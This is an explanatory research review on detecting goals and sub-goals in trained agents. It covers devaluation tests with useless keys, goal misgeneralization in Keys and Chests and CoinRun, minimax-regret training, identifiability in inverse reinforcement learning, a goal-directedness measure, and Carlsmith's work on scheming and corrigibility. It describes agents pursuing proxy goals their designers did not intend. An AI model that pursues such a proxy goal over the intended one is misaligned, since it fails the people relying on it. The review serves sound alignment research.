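With a locked door, the model fetched the key every time and hardly ever made an unnecessary move. But the prompt included the rule that a key opens a door and that the model must pick it up before going to a door that blocks the way. It also included, before each move, whether the agent was carrying the key. The model had to recognise when the rule applied and find a route, but this was not a test of a latent sub-goal, because the model did not have to discover the intermediate objective or remember whether it had achieved it.

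The useless keys still had some influence. In the grids without a door, only about 3 per cent of the model's moves were suboptimal, but 75 per cent of those took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games and does not always suppress this association in favour of the goal in the prompt. The prompt may also be a cause, because it includes several sentences on the importance of picking up keys.

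The preference for the route with a key is harder to judge. The model took that route 67.3 per cent of the time, well above the 50 per cent we might expect if it had no preference. But the researchers do not report how often it took the same route in matching grids with no key, so some of the difference could come from the layout. The model reached the goal slightly more often in the grids without a key (75.5 per cent of the time) than in those with one (71.4 per cent).

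### Before and after reasoning

Arghal and colleagues also probed the model's activations in the grid world, at the end of the prompt and again after the model finished reasoning. Their map probe received the activations and the coordinates of one square, and predicted whether that square was occupied by the agent, the goal or a wall, or was open space or padding outside the grid. They reconstructed a map by repeating this for every square.

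Before the agent reasoned, a probe with a hidden layer identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly, while linear probes reached at most about 39 per cent. The probe with a hidden layer often marked several squares near the true goal as the goal, but its best single guess was on average less than two steps away. In the reported comparison, map accuracy fell from 75 per cent before reasoning to 60 per cent afterwards.

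Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once, without using its earlier predictions to guess the later ones. This made it harder for the probe to construct a plan by itself. It predicted the next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time from activations before the agent reasoned, and 66.5 per cent of the time from activations afterwards. For sequences of five or more moves, the activations from before reasoning gave more accurate predictions. The probe got the first five moves right from these activations in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guesses.

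Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model from a broad picture of the grid and the route towards the choice of the next move. But by the second measurement, the model had already written out its reasoning, which may have stated the move, so reading the move from the activations at that point is weak evidence of planning. The signal before reasoning is more relevant to the timing test, but random guessing is a weak baseline. A probe that had learned only that agents often continue in the same direction would beat it, and so might a probe with hidden layers given the grid directly.

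The researchers also checked whether the model's mistakes made sense on the blurred map decoded from it. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. Some would match by chance, because two of the four directions are often equally good. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded map, so the probe had not recovered everything the model used.

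Arghal and colleagues tried to change the model's move by copying activations between runs in which the agent or the goal stood in different places, so that different moves were best. Replacing the activations in any one of three layers never changed the move in 456 attempts. Replacing them in all layers at once changed the move, but only at the positions of the grid's symbols or just before the answer. Replacing them at the symbols amounts to showing the model a different grid, and replacing them just before the answer amounts to copying the answer from the other run, so neither isolates a plan.

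All of this probing and patching used grids with a single goal and no key, and the map probe had no category for keys. The model reliably fetched a key when it needed one, but nobody has tested whether its activations represented "get the key" before it set off.

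## Testing with intermediate objects that have become useless

When Arghal and colleagues removed the locked door but left the key in the grid, their language model still took the key in 17 per cent of runs. In a simple uselessness test like this one, the experimenter makes an object useless for the goal, leaves it in view, and records whether the agent still pursues it. An agent that fetches keys because they open doors should stop fetching them when there is no door to unlock.

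The agent must be able to see that the door is open, and it must not learn during the test. Otherwise, a few wasted trips could teach it to ignore the key, and the experimenter would be measuring how fast it learns. Freezing the weights is enough to prevent this in a neural network.

### The test in animal learning

Psychologists began using a version of this test in the 1980s to separate habits from goal-directed actions, according to *Place vs. Response Learning*. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the usual procedure. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then give it pellets away from the lever and inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill, so it comes to dislike the pellets. Control rats receive the pellets and the injection on separate days.

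Finally, the rat gets the lever back, but pressing no longer produces pellets. If it presses less than the control rats, its pressing was goal-directed, because it must have learned that the lever brings the pellet, which it no longer wants. If it presses just as much, although it would refuse the pellet, the pressing is a habit. Withholding the pellets has the same purpose as freezing the network's weights, since a rat that received a pellet could learn from it.

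*Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* notes that experimenters can also leave the reward alone and change the connection between the behaviour and the reward. Opening the door does this, because the gem is as valuable as before and only the key has lost its use. With a goal-conditioned policy, experimenters can instead make the gem itself irrelevant by changing the goal input from "gem" to "exit". If nothing on the way to the exit is locked, the key becomes useless too.

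Practice alone does not always produce a habit. Bouton and his colleagues trained rats to press a lever only while a tone was playing. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats still pressed less once they disliked the pellet. In another experiment, rats formed a habit if they could earn a pellet during every tone, but not if they earned one during only half of the tones. Bouton suggests that rats pay less attention to their actions when the reward is certain. This explanation may not apply to neural networks, but a key in Heist is just as dependable, because every lock needs one.

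Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, point out that a change in behaviour after devaluation confirms goal-directed control, but a lack of change is not enough to confirm a habit. Researchers also have to show that a particular stimulus controls the response. Similarly, a detour to a useless key shows that the agent failed to take the key's uselessness into account, which could happen for several reasons.

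### How large a preference the test can detect

Suppose the corridor's door is open. The gem is four steps away, so going straight to it is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.656. Fetching the key first still takes ten steps and is worth 0.349, so an agent that values only the gem should leave the key.

Now suppose training has left the agent with a private bonus b for the key, meaning that it acts as if picking up the key earned a reward of b. It reaches the key in three steps, so the bonus adds 0.9³ · b = 0.729b to the value of the detour. The detour is worth taking if

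0.349 + 0.729b > 0.656

which requires b to be greater than about 0.42.

| Private bonus | Value of going straight to the gem | Value of fetching the key first | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.656 | 0.349 | Goes to the gem |
| 0.2 | 0.656 | 0.494 | Goes to the gem |
| 0.5 | 0.656 | 0.713 | Fetches the key |

When the door is locked, the agent has to fetch the key anyway, so any positive bonus b produces the same behaviour as b = 0. Training with locked doors therefore creates no pressure to remove the bonus, and observing the agent under those conditions can't reveal it. Testing with the door open reveals a bonus of 0.5 but not one of 0.2.

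An agent that passes the test may therefore still value the key a little. Moving the key closer makes the test more sensitive. If the key is one step to the left, the detour adds only two steps and the threshold falls to about 0.14, so the test would detect the bonus of 0.2.

The discount rate has an even larger effect. At 0.999, the threshold in the original corridor is only 0.006, because a delay of six steps barely reduces the agent's discounted reward. Both studies of surplus keys described below trained their agents with this discount rate.

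### Keys and Chests

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted Heist into a game called Keys and Chests. The agent moves through a maze and collects keys, which then appear in an inventory in the top right corner of the screen. If the agent reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and one key disappears from the inventory. The agent earns reward only for opening chests.

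The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. Every key could open a chest, so the agent never had to compare its keys with the remaining chests. Langosco and colleagues then tested it on levels with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless.

The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it tried to collect the keys displayed in its inventory, and spent the rest of the episode trying while a chest remained unopened. Its average reward was much lower on the test levels than on the training levels. Langosco and colleagues describe the collection of surplus keys as routine, but they don't report how often either behaviour occurred.

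They conclude that the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. This strategy earned a high reward in training, and they suggest that it was easier to learn because the agent succeeded at collecting keys more often than at opening chests.

Collecting surplus keys and pursuing the keys in the inventory are different kinds of evidence. At a discount rate of 0.999, opening a chest 20 steps late reduces its value by only 2 per cent, so an agent could collect surplus keys with very little loss. An agent that pursues the inventory keys loses much more, because it never opens the remaining chest. But the inventory keys, like the key painted on the maze wall, look like keys that can be collected when they can't be. The agent may have failed to tell a key in the inventory from a key in the maze, as both appear in the same image.

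### When the agent's own success makes an object useless

In Keys and Chests, the surplus keys appear in levels that differ from the agent's training levels from the start. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) studies a game in which objects become useless partway through an episode. The agent earns 1 for each apple it collects and loses 1 when a monster catches it without a shield. A shield earns nothing, but if the agent is carrying one when a monster attacks, the monster and the shield both disappear. Once all the monsters are gone, shields are useless.

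Shah and colleagues trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and then tested them for 200 steps. The agents often destroyed all the monsters, after which they shifted somewhat towards apples but kept collecting shields. They gathered fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes.

Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced grids without monsters. In the test, they behaved almost exactly like the agents trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent moving at random. The comparison with random movement is useful because an agent can pick up an object by accident on its way somewhere else. Langosco and colleagues did not report an equivalent rate for surplus keys.

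Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Their prompt contained ten examples in which a computer asked a user for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. When the new expression was 6 + 2, Gopher first generated a question about the value of 6. The questions in the examples were needed to evaluate the expressions, and the prompt included an instruction to answer once all the values were known. But every example included questions, so Gopher may have been copying the format of the dialogue.

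### Training on the levels where the agent loses most

If too few useless objects in training cause the problem, adding more should help. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied how many levels with surplus keys the agents met. Levels in their version of Keys and Chests had either 3 keys and 10 chests or 10 keys and 3 chests. An episode ended when the agent had opened as many chests as the keys allowed, or after 128 steps. The observation showed the agent's inventory in a separate channel, which should make the keys it held easier to distinguish from keys in the maze.

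Under ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mixture, agents did badly on levels with 10 keys until these made up about 10 per cent of the mixture. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also measured the average number of keys the agents carried. An agent can use at most three keys on these levels, so they took a higher average as a sign that it was giving keys too much priority. The measure includes keys on the shortest route to a chest, which the agent could collect without a detour. Even so, the agents that earned less reward also carried more keys, which suggests that over-collecting does not depend on mistaking the inventory for part of the maze.

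Rare levels have so little influence because the loss on them is averaged over all levels. In the corridor, an agent that always fetches the key loses 0.307 when the door is open. If the door is open in one level out of 100, the average loss is only about 0.003. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training stops once a policy is within ε of the best average reward. If the levels that reveal the wrong goal make up no more than a fraction ε of training, a policy that pursues the wrong goal can still meet this criterion.

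Their alternative is to choose levels by regret, which is the best value any policy could achieve on a level minus the value the agent achieves. The agent that always fetches the key has a regret of 0 when the door is locked and 0.307 when it is open. A program that selects high-regret levels would therefore keep choosing open doors until the agent stopped making the detour. The method is called "minimax regret" because it aims to minimise the largest regret on any level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of this minimum is also within ε of the best possible value on any mixture of the available levels.

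The proof assumes that training can find the levels with the most regret. In practice, the researchers used approximate methods. The most advanced of these, ACCEL, works roughly as follows.

1. Draw new levels from the mixture and let the agent play them without learning from them, to estimate its regret.
2. Keep the levels with the highest estimated regret in a store of 4,096.
3. Train the agent on levels from the store and update the estimates.
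4. Make 12 small random changes to each of these levels, such as moving a wall or a key, and add the new versions to the store if their regret is high.

The researchers calculated regret exactly, using a program that compared 21,600 orders of collecting keys and opening chests. With these exact values, ACCEL produced agents that handled surplus keys well at every non-zero share of levels with such keys, down to one in 100,000. A simpler method that stores levels without editing them was less robust.

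No program can calculate the best possible value for most tasks, so the researchers also tried an estimate based on the highest reward the agent had ever achieved on the level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. This estimate misses any detour that the agent has always taken. If the corridor agent has always fetched the key, its highest reward with the door open is 0.349, so its estimated regret is zero even though its true regret is 0.307.

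Successful training of this kind changes the agent's behaviour but doesn't show what the agent has learned instead. The agent may work out how many keys it needs, or it may have a reflex with a second cue, such as "ignore keys when there are few chests". The original test can no longer distinguish the two, because surplus keys are now familiar to the agent. A new test would have to make keys useless in another way, for example by walling off nine of the ten chests.

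### Explanations for a wasted detour

An agent may fetch a useless key because it values the key itself, as in the example with the private bonus, or because it has a reflex triggered by a cue. An unfamiliar scene may also confuse the agent, leading it to make many kinds of mistakes. Or training may have put too little pressure on it to avoid detours, so it wanders into keys without being drawn to them. The following tests would distinguish between each pair of explanations.

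| Explanations | Test | Expected results |
|---|---|---|
| Valued key or reflex | Keep the key where it is and change the length of the route to the gem | If the agent values the key, it skips the key when the detour costs too much; a reflex does not depend on the cost |
| Valued key or confusion | Provide an unfamiliar number of keys, with a chest for each | If the agent values keys, it collects them efficiently; a confused agent performs badly |
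| Valued key or too little pressure | Offer two equally short routes to the gem, with a useless key on one | If the agent values the key, it prefers that route; a wandering agent has no preference |
| Reflex or confusion | Put one useless key in an otherwise familiar scene | A reflex still produces the detour; confusion should not |
| Reflex or too little pressure | Replace the useless key with a neutral object | A reflex makes the agent visit the key more often; a wandering agent visits both about equally |
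| Confusion or too little pressure | Add levels with surplus keys to training, but make delay free | Familiarity should cure confusion; wandering should continue |

In the corridor, the first test works even if the key stays three steps away. With a bonus of 0.5, the agent fetches the key when the gem is three or more steps away in the other direction, but goes straight to the gem when it is one or two steps away. A reflex triggered only by the key would produce the detour in both cases. An agent might also have a reflex for nearby gems, so in a maze it would be better to change the route with walls and leave the gem in place.

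The existing experiments leave several of these explanations open. The agents in Keys and Chests could still find their way around and collect keys, which counts against general confusion but not against a specific failure to recognise when a key is useless. Adding levels with surplus keys makes the scenes more familiar and also penalises detours, so the improvement that Abdel Sadek and colleagues found is compatible with either explanation. Arghal and colleagues tried something close to the two-route test but did not report a baseline for the same route with no key.

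The critic, the part of a PPO agent that estimates future reward, may assign high value to something other than what the agent's policy pursues, so it is an uncertain test of whether the agent values a key. Langosco and colleagues studied an agent trained in CoinRun, a game in which the coin had always been beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to that wall, whether or not the coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent walked through it all 114 times that it got there.

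Neither Langosco and colleagues nor Abdel Sadek and colleagues probed their agents for a variable that encodes "get the key". The Heist network that took the blue key first even without locks would be a good one to probe, because researchers have already found a map in it of the regions it will visit. An experimenter could put a useless key in one arm of the maze and check whether the map still marks that arm, then erase the mark and see whether the detour stops.

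## What can be inferred about the agent's goal

An agent's detour to a useless key doesn't show what the agent is pursuing, or even whether it has a goal at all. Four existing accounts of such agents predict the same behavior in scenes like those in training, where the key always helps, but different behavior elsewhere.

### Four accounts of one agent

In the most familiar account, the agent has a single goal and works out the means as it needs them. Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* describes a "goal slot" attached to a "goal-pursuing engine", which includes the agent's model of the world and its ability to reason about means. Replacing "gem" with "exit" in the slot should make the same engine pursue the exit instead. Carlsmith calls this "clean" goal-directedness and considers it very much an open question whether trained networks are built this way.

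On this account, the key is valuable only because it can lead to the gem. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* distinguishes terminal value, which an event has whatever happens afterwards, from instrumental value, which depends on what the event will lead to. In the corridor with the locked door, an agent that has just picked up the key is in a state worth 0.9⁷ = 0.478. All of that value comes from the gem, so adding it to the gem's value would count the gem twice. If the key can no longer lead to the gem, it is worth nothing. People usually recognise when something has lost its instrumental value in this way. As *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* points out, they rarely drive to the supermarket for chocolate they know has sold out.

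Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, replaces the single goal with many influences on decisions, called shards, each active in its own context. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner was a postdoc, gives the example of a friend's smile, which is rewarding and strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to spend time with the friend. Pope and Turner were writing about people, but Udell's overview *Shard Theory* (2022) extends the theory to reinforcement-learning agents in general.

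In the maze, the reward for the gem would also strengthen whatever made the agent turn towards the key earlier in the episode. The resulting key shard could be more than a reflex. Pope and Turner compare shards to bidders that each favour plans expected to lead to a certain outcome, so a key shard might support a route to a key even if the agent has never taken that route before. The theory is weak because it does not predict how strong each shard will be, and almost any mixture of keys taken and keys left would fit some set of strengths.

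The goal misgeneralization account still assumes that the agent has a single goal, but not the one its designers intended. If collecting keys went along with reward in every training level, training would not have favored an agent that wanted what the designers wanted over one that wanted keys. Langosco and colleagues described their Keys and Chests agent in these terms. Such an agent may reason about means as well as any other, but its goal is to get keys.

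The last account doesn't attribute a goal to the model. Carlsmith imagines a sceptic who says only that the model is a policy that gets high reward on the training distribution. The sceptic accepts that the model may do competent-looking things elsewhere but won't predict what they will be, so no test can refute this view. A stronger version, which a test could refute, holds that the network maps scenes to actions and contains nothing that functions as a goal.

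None of these accounts comes with a worked-out list of predictions. For the maze agent, the following seem to be their natural consequences.

| Account | Decoding | Steering | Change of scene | Useless key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One goal, the gem | "Get the key" is decodable when the key is needed, if the agent stores its next step at all | Making the network represent the door as open stops the fetching | The objective changes when the door opens, even if the key stays in view | Leaves it |
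| Drives | The strength of the key drive is decodable and follows the context | Strengthening the drive produces more fetching, whatever the state of the door | The objective changes when a familiar context appears | Takes it unless another drive is stronger |
| Proxy goal, keys | "Get the key" is decodable whenever a key is within reach | Representing the door as open changes the route at most | The agent finds new ways to reach keys | Takes it, even at the expense of the gem |
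| Scene-to-action mapping | The activations add nothing about later objectives beyond a good description of the scene | Edits change single movements or what the agent seems to see | Behaviour depends on resemblance to training scenes | Takes it if the scene resembles those where fetching paid |

Decoding is the least useful method for telling the accounts apart. If a probe can decode "key next" from the agent, that result fits every account except the strong version of the mapping account. A failed probe doesn't refute the single-goal account either, because the corridor agent fetches the key without storing that objective.

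Editing the network's representation of the door would be more informative. The picture would still show a locked door and a key, but the rest of the network would receive a representation of an open door. If the fetching stopped, the agent must have been fetching the key because of the door. The maze experiments described earlier did not include this edit.

The accounts are also more compatible than the table suggests. The goal in Carlsmith's account could be a proxy goal, and a set of drives could include a drive for gems that usually outweighs the others. The best account may also vary between situations or between agents. The Sokoban agent's routes can be revised, and they look more like means worked out as needed, while the Craftax agent's tendencies can be transplanted and look more like drives.

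### Why behaviour underdetermines the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward an agent is maximising from its behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) called the main obstacle "degeneracy", meaning that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, the reward is the same everywhere, and any behaviour is optimal. They proposed choosing the reward that best separates the observed policy from worse ones. This method selects a reward, but it gives no reason to think the agent is maximising that reward rather than another.

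Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much remains open. They considered an agent that maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its actions varied, weighted by a number λ. It takes better actions more often, without always taking the best one. Suppose an observer knows the rules of the environment, the discount rate, λ and the exact probability π(a|s) of every action in every state. The observer can still choose any function v of the states and construct a reward that fits:

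f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

Here T(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. An agent with reward f behaves exactly as observed, and v is its value function.

Suppose an agent at a fork goes left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. If v is zero everywhere, the reward is log 0.8 = −0.22 for going left and log 0.2 = −1.61 for going right, so the step to the left is itself more rewarding. If v is instead 1 at the fork, 2 on the left and 0 on the right, the rewards become −1.02 for left and −0.61 for right. The step to the right is now more rewarding, but the agent still usually goes left because it can get more reward afterwards. With matching rewards in the other states, the two agents behave identically. Similarly, an agent rewarded for getting keys and one rewarded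 for what keys lead to can behave identically even though their rewards differ.

Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions in each, the reward consists of n × k numbers. The policy gives only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The n missing numbers are the values of the states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result from finite sets of states and actions to much more general sets, including continuous ones.

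### What a second environment can settle

Cao and colleagues also proved that if an observer sees optimal behaviour for the same reward under two different discount rates, or under two sufficiently different sets of rules, then at most one reward fits both, apart from an added constant. This supports testing agents in altered scenes, but the alteration has to be large. Opening the door in the corridor changes the outcome of only one step, which rules out some rewards but doesn't meet the theorem's condition.

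The theorem also allows for cases where no reward fits the agent's behaviour in both environments. This would suggest that the agent has no single fixed goal, whether the gem or a proxy, or that it pursues its goal poorly in at least one environment. For example, the agent may have reflexes that happened to work in the first environment.

Some different reward functions have the same best policies in every environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) identifies which changes to a reward leave the best policies unchanged. The best-known is potential shaping, which assigns each state s a potential Υ(s) and adds γΥ(s′) − Υ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor.

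Suppose the potential in the corridor is 0.5 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, including after the episode ends. The agent then receives 0.45 for picking up the key, loses 0.05 on each step while carrying it, and gets 0.5 at the end instead of 1. Discounted back to the start, these changes sum to zero. The agent fetches the key when the door is locked and ignores it when the door is open, just as an agent that valued only the gem would. In the earlier calculation, no later loss cancelled the private bonus, so the agent's behavior with an open door could reveal it.

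Potential shaping is consistent with the theorem about two environments. The theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action, but the shaped reward also depends on the next state.

We may also be unable to infer what an agent would do when it cannot follow its best policy. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), in all but the most trivial environments there are rewards that have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently. With the door locked, an agent with a private bonus of 0.5 for the key has the same best policy as one that wants only the gem. But picking up the key and then standing still is worth 0.36 to the first agent and nothing to the second. This difference matters if somebody removes the gem, because only the first agent still gains by picking up the key.

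### What evidence from inside can add

Behaviour alone does not determine the value function, but Cao and colleagues show that the policy and value function together determine the reward. An agent trained with PPO has a critic that estimates values, so an experimenter might be able to calculate the agent's goal from these estimates.

The critic learns to predict the reward that the designers gave, so its values would tend to reproduce that reward, at least in familiar scenes, even if the policy had come to pursue something else. In CoinRun, for example, the critic's values did not match what the policy pursued. The numbers in the formula have to be the values the policy acts on, and a policy network may not contain any such values.

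Internal evidence is more useful for tracing what activates an objective. If researchers found a variable for "get the key" that passed the steering test, they would know that it causes the agent to fetch the key, but not whether the key is a means to another goal. To find out, they would also have to learn what the variable depends on, for example by editing the network's representations of the door, the gem and the goal input in turn. If the variable depends only on the agent seeing a key, the agent has something close to a reflex, even if its walk to the key looks purposeful.

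Such experiments cover only the mechanism the researchers found, in the scenes they tried. Another part of the network might control the agent's behavior in a different scene. The experiments also would not remove every ambiguity about the reward. A network might represent rewards like those of the shaped corridor agent, with 0.45 for the key and a penalty for carrying it. Its activations could reveal this even though no test of its choices would. Whether that agent values the key for its own sake then seems to depend partly on how we choose to describe it.

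### A measure of goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) asked to what extent an agent can be seen as pursuing a given goal. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is based on how much better we can predict an agent's behaviour by assuming it has a candidate goal than by guessing at random.

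1. Choose a candidate goal and write it as a utility function U, which gives a number to each outcome.
2. For every level of competence at U, take the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, this policy chooses action a with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected U after a). At β = 0 it is random, and as β grows it comes to choose only the best action.
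3. Find the β that best predicts what the agent really does, and subtract the score of random guessing.

When the agent sees the full state and has k actions to choose from at each step, this gives

MEG(π) = max over β of E[ Σₜ ( log π_β(aₜ|sₜ) − log(1/k) ) ]

where π is the agent's policy, π_β is the predicting policy, and the average is over the agent's own behaviour.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and walks towards it 80 per cent of the time. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction of the mouse's behaviour from this utility sets β, the weight on utility, to log 2, which gives an 80 per cent chance of going to the cheese. This prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese would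 score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and so would one that always avoids it, because consistent avoidance counts as equally good evidence of a goal.

Each score is for an agent paired with a candidate goal. In a maze reduced to one decision, the agent chooses whether to fetch the key. It needs the key to get the gem if the door is locked, but gets the gem with or without the key if the door is open. One agent fetches the key only when the door is locked, and another always fetches it. Applying the definition gives these scores.

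| Agent | Candidate goal | Door always locked | Door open half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches the key only when needed | Having the key | 0.69 | 0 |
| Fetches the key only when needed | Having the gem | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Always fetches the key | Having the key | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always fetches the key | Having the gem | 0.69 | 0.35 |

For both agents, the key looks as much like a final goal as the gem does while the door stays locked. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions are related to an outcome only through certain intermediate variables, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the outcome. They call these variables "pseudo-terminal goals". The theorem does not apply to the key if the door is sometimes open, because a rational agent then wants the key in some episodes and not in others.

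The gem's score of 0.35 is low for a different reason. When the door is open, both choices lead to the gem, so the goal of reaching the gem doesn't predict which one the agent will make. If the candidate goal were reaching the gem as soon as possible, the agent that fetches the key only when needed would score the full 0.69. An experimenter who didn't consider speed would underestimate how goal-directed the agent is.

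MacDermott and colleagues found a related effect in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge. They enlarged the goal area from one square to four and measured how goal-directed the best policy was in each version. Its score for the true reward fell as the task became easier, because success was weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. The score stayed high when they searched over many possible utility functions. The policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a goal consisting of only those squares predicted its behavior better than the reward for which it was optimal.

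The measure can also be uninformative if the candidate goals are badly chosen. If these goals may refer to the agent's own actions, any policy that always does the same thing in the same state gets the maximum score, because the goal of taking exactly those actions predicts its behaviour perfectly. The score is averaged over the agent's ordinary behaviour, so two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference leads them to different states. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that methods based on a network's internals could avoid some of these problems, and they hope to apply the measure to utility functions that take a network's hidden states as input.

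### Whether means are a different kind of goal

The measure just described treats both means and ends as utility functions. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argue in *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing Than Terminal Goals* that this leaves something out. In their example, a person whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake has run out of cocoa powder. The baker would not mind if the oven melted ten minutes after the cake was done, but if it melted just after the baker bought the cocoa, the cocoa would be useless. The sub-goal of getting cocoa therefore includes unstated conditions, such as not breaking the eggs on the way out.

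A restaurant chef who bakes a cake for the sake of the business does not know what customers will order tomorrow, so the chef has reason to avoid wasting anything other dishes might need. Other chefs are working towards the same end, which gives each a reason to be predictable and to leave the eggs where the rest can find them. Wentworth and Lorell think this behavior resembles corrigibility, which means not getting in the way of people who want to oversee or correct a system. They suggest building an AI system that has only instrumental goals and no final goal.

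The last step is the most doubtful. The chefs are considerate because they want the same restaurant to succeed, and agents with a shared final goal would have the same reason to coordinate. Wentworth and Lorell admit that such a chef might be willing to harm a taxi driver in another city. They answer that many goals require the same resources, so an agent that protected those resources for everybody would rarely obstruct anyone. But it is unclear why an agent would protect them for people whose goals it does not share.

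The narrower claim about cocoa does not depend on any of this, and it suggests an experiment. Suppose the shortest way to the key crosses a bridge that collapses behind the agent, and the agent needs the bridge to get back to the door. A detour to the key takes two steps longer. If the agent wants the key in order to get the gem, it should take the detour, because crossing the bridge would leave it with no way to the gem. The detour makes the whole journey 12 steps long, which gives it a value of 0.9¹² = 0.282. If the agent wants only the key, it should cross the bridge.

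The conditions attached to a means should make the agent's activations depend on the rest of the plan. Researchers could test this by using steering to switch on a variable for "get the key", first in this maze and then in one with a second way back. If the variable encodes a means in Wentworth and Lorell's sense, the agent should take the detour in the first maze and the bridge in the second, and a probe should be able to detect the difference before the agent moves. If the agent crosses the bridge in both mazes, the variable acts like a final goal while it is active. If it takes the detour in both, it may have learned to avoid fragile bridges.

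The last possibility matters for the ant, which had to reach one colour without stepping on the others. Its sub-goals came with a condition, but the condition was the same in every recording, so the ant could have learned it as part of how to walk. The Sokoban network is a better candidate, since it delays pushing one box to let another through. The experiments show that its routes adjust to each other, but they have not isolated a sub-goal together with its conditions. Wentworth and Lorell leave open the "type signature" of an instrumental goal, their term for an exact account of what such a goal consists of. Until someone supplies that account, researchers can test for particular conditions but not for instrumental goals as a category.

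### Between habit and pursuit

Carlsmith distinguishes clean goal-directedness from a "messy" kind, which arises from a tangle of local heuristics, impulses and desires. In a messy mind, it is hard to say where final goals end and means, beliefs and abilities begin. He connects this with the term "sphex-ish", which describes behaviour that looks purposeful until a small change in the situation shows how brittle it is. He regards the difference between the two kinds as a matter of degree and suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle.

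People can reason their way through an unfamiliar task, often well enough on the first attempt. They may also take a cookie as they pass the jar, without having wanted one beforehand or decided to take it. A bond trader's instincts can outperform explicit reasoning in a familiar market because they are faster, but they may fail in a cryptocurrency market. Carlsmith concludes that the need to adapt to many environments favours explicit reasoning, while the need for speed in a narrow range of environments favours heuristics. Since every real mind has limited resources and experience, even very advanced AI systems may keep some of both.

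The maze agent's training was narrow in this sense. If the door was always locked, a tendency to fetch keys worked as well as reasoning about them and probably took less computation. If doors were open in some levels, the agent might learn to check the door in familiar rooms but still fetch the key in unfamiliar ones. Whether the key is a means or an end for that agent may have no single answer, but researchers could still measure how often it fetches useless keys, and in which scenes.

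Carlsmith also doubts that one can always change what a messy mind wants without affecting its abilities. He imagines two factory-farm workers with similar general abilities. One loves the work, and the other is an animal-rights advocate earning money for animal charities. The advocate will probably do the job worse, because his compassion affects what he notices and how firmly he handles the animals, as well as what he wants. If a network's objectives and skills overlap in the same way, steering it towards a new objective could make it less competent even when the edit reached a real sub-goal. Because the steering test requires competence to stay intact, it may reject some real sub-goals in messy agents.

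Carlsmith admits that he is not fully clear about the distinction himself. One danger he mentions is confusing levels of description, since even the cleanest pursuit of a goal consists of small computations that do not look goal-directed on their own. A complete map of the Sokoban network's kernels would describe both how the network maps scenes to actions and how it plans. Finding only simple local steps inside an agent therefore does not show that it has no goal. Researchers also have to see how the steps work together when the scene changes.
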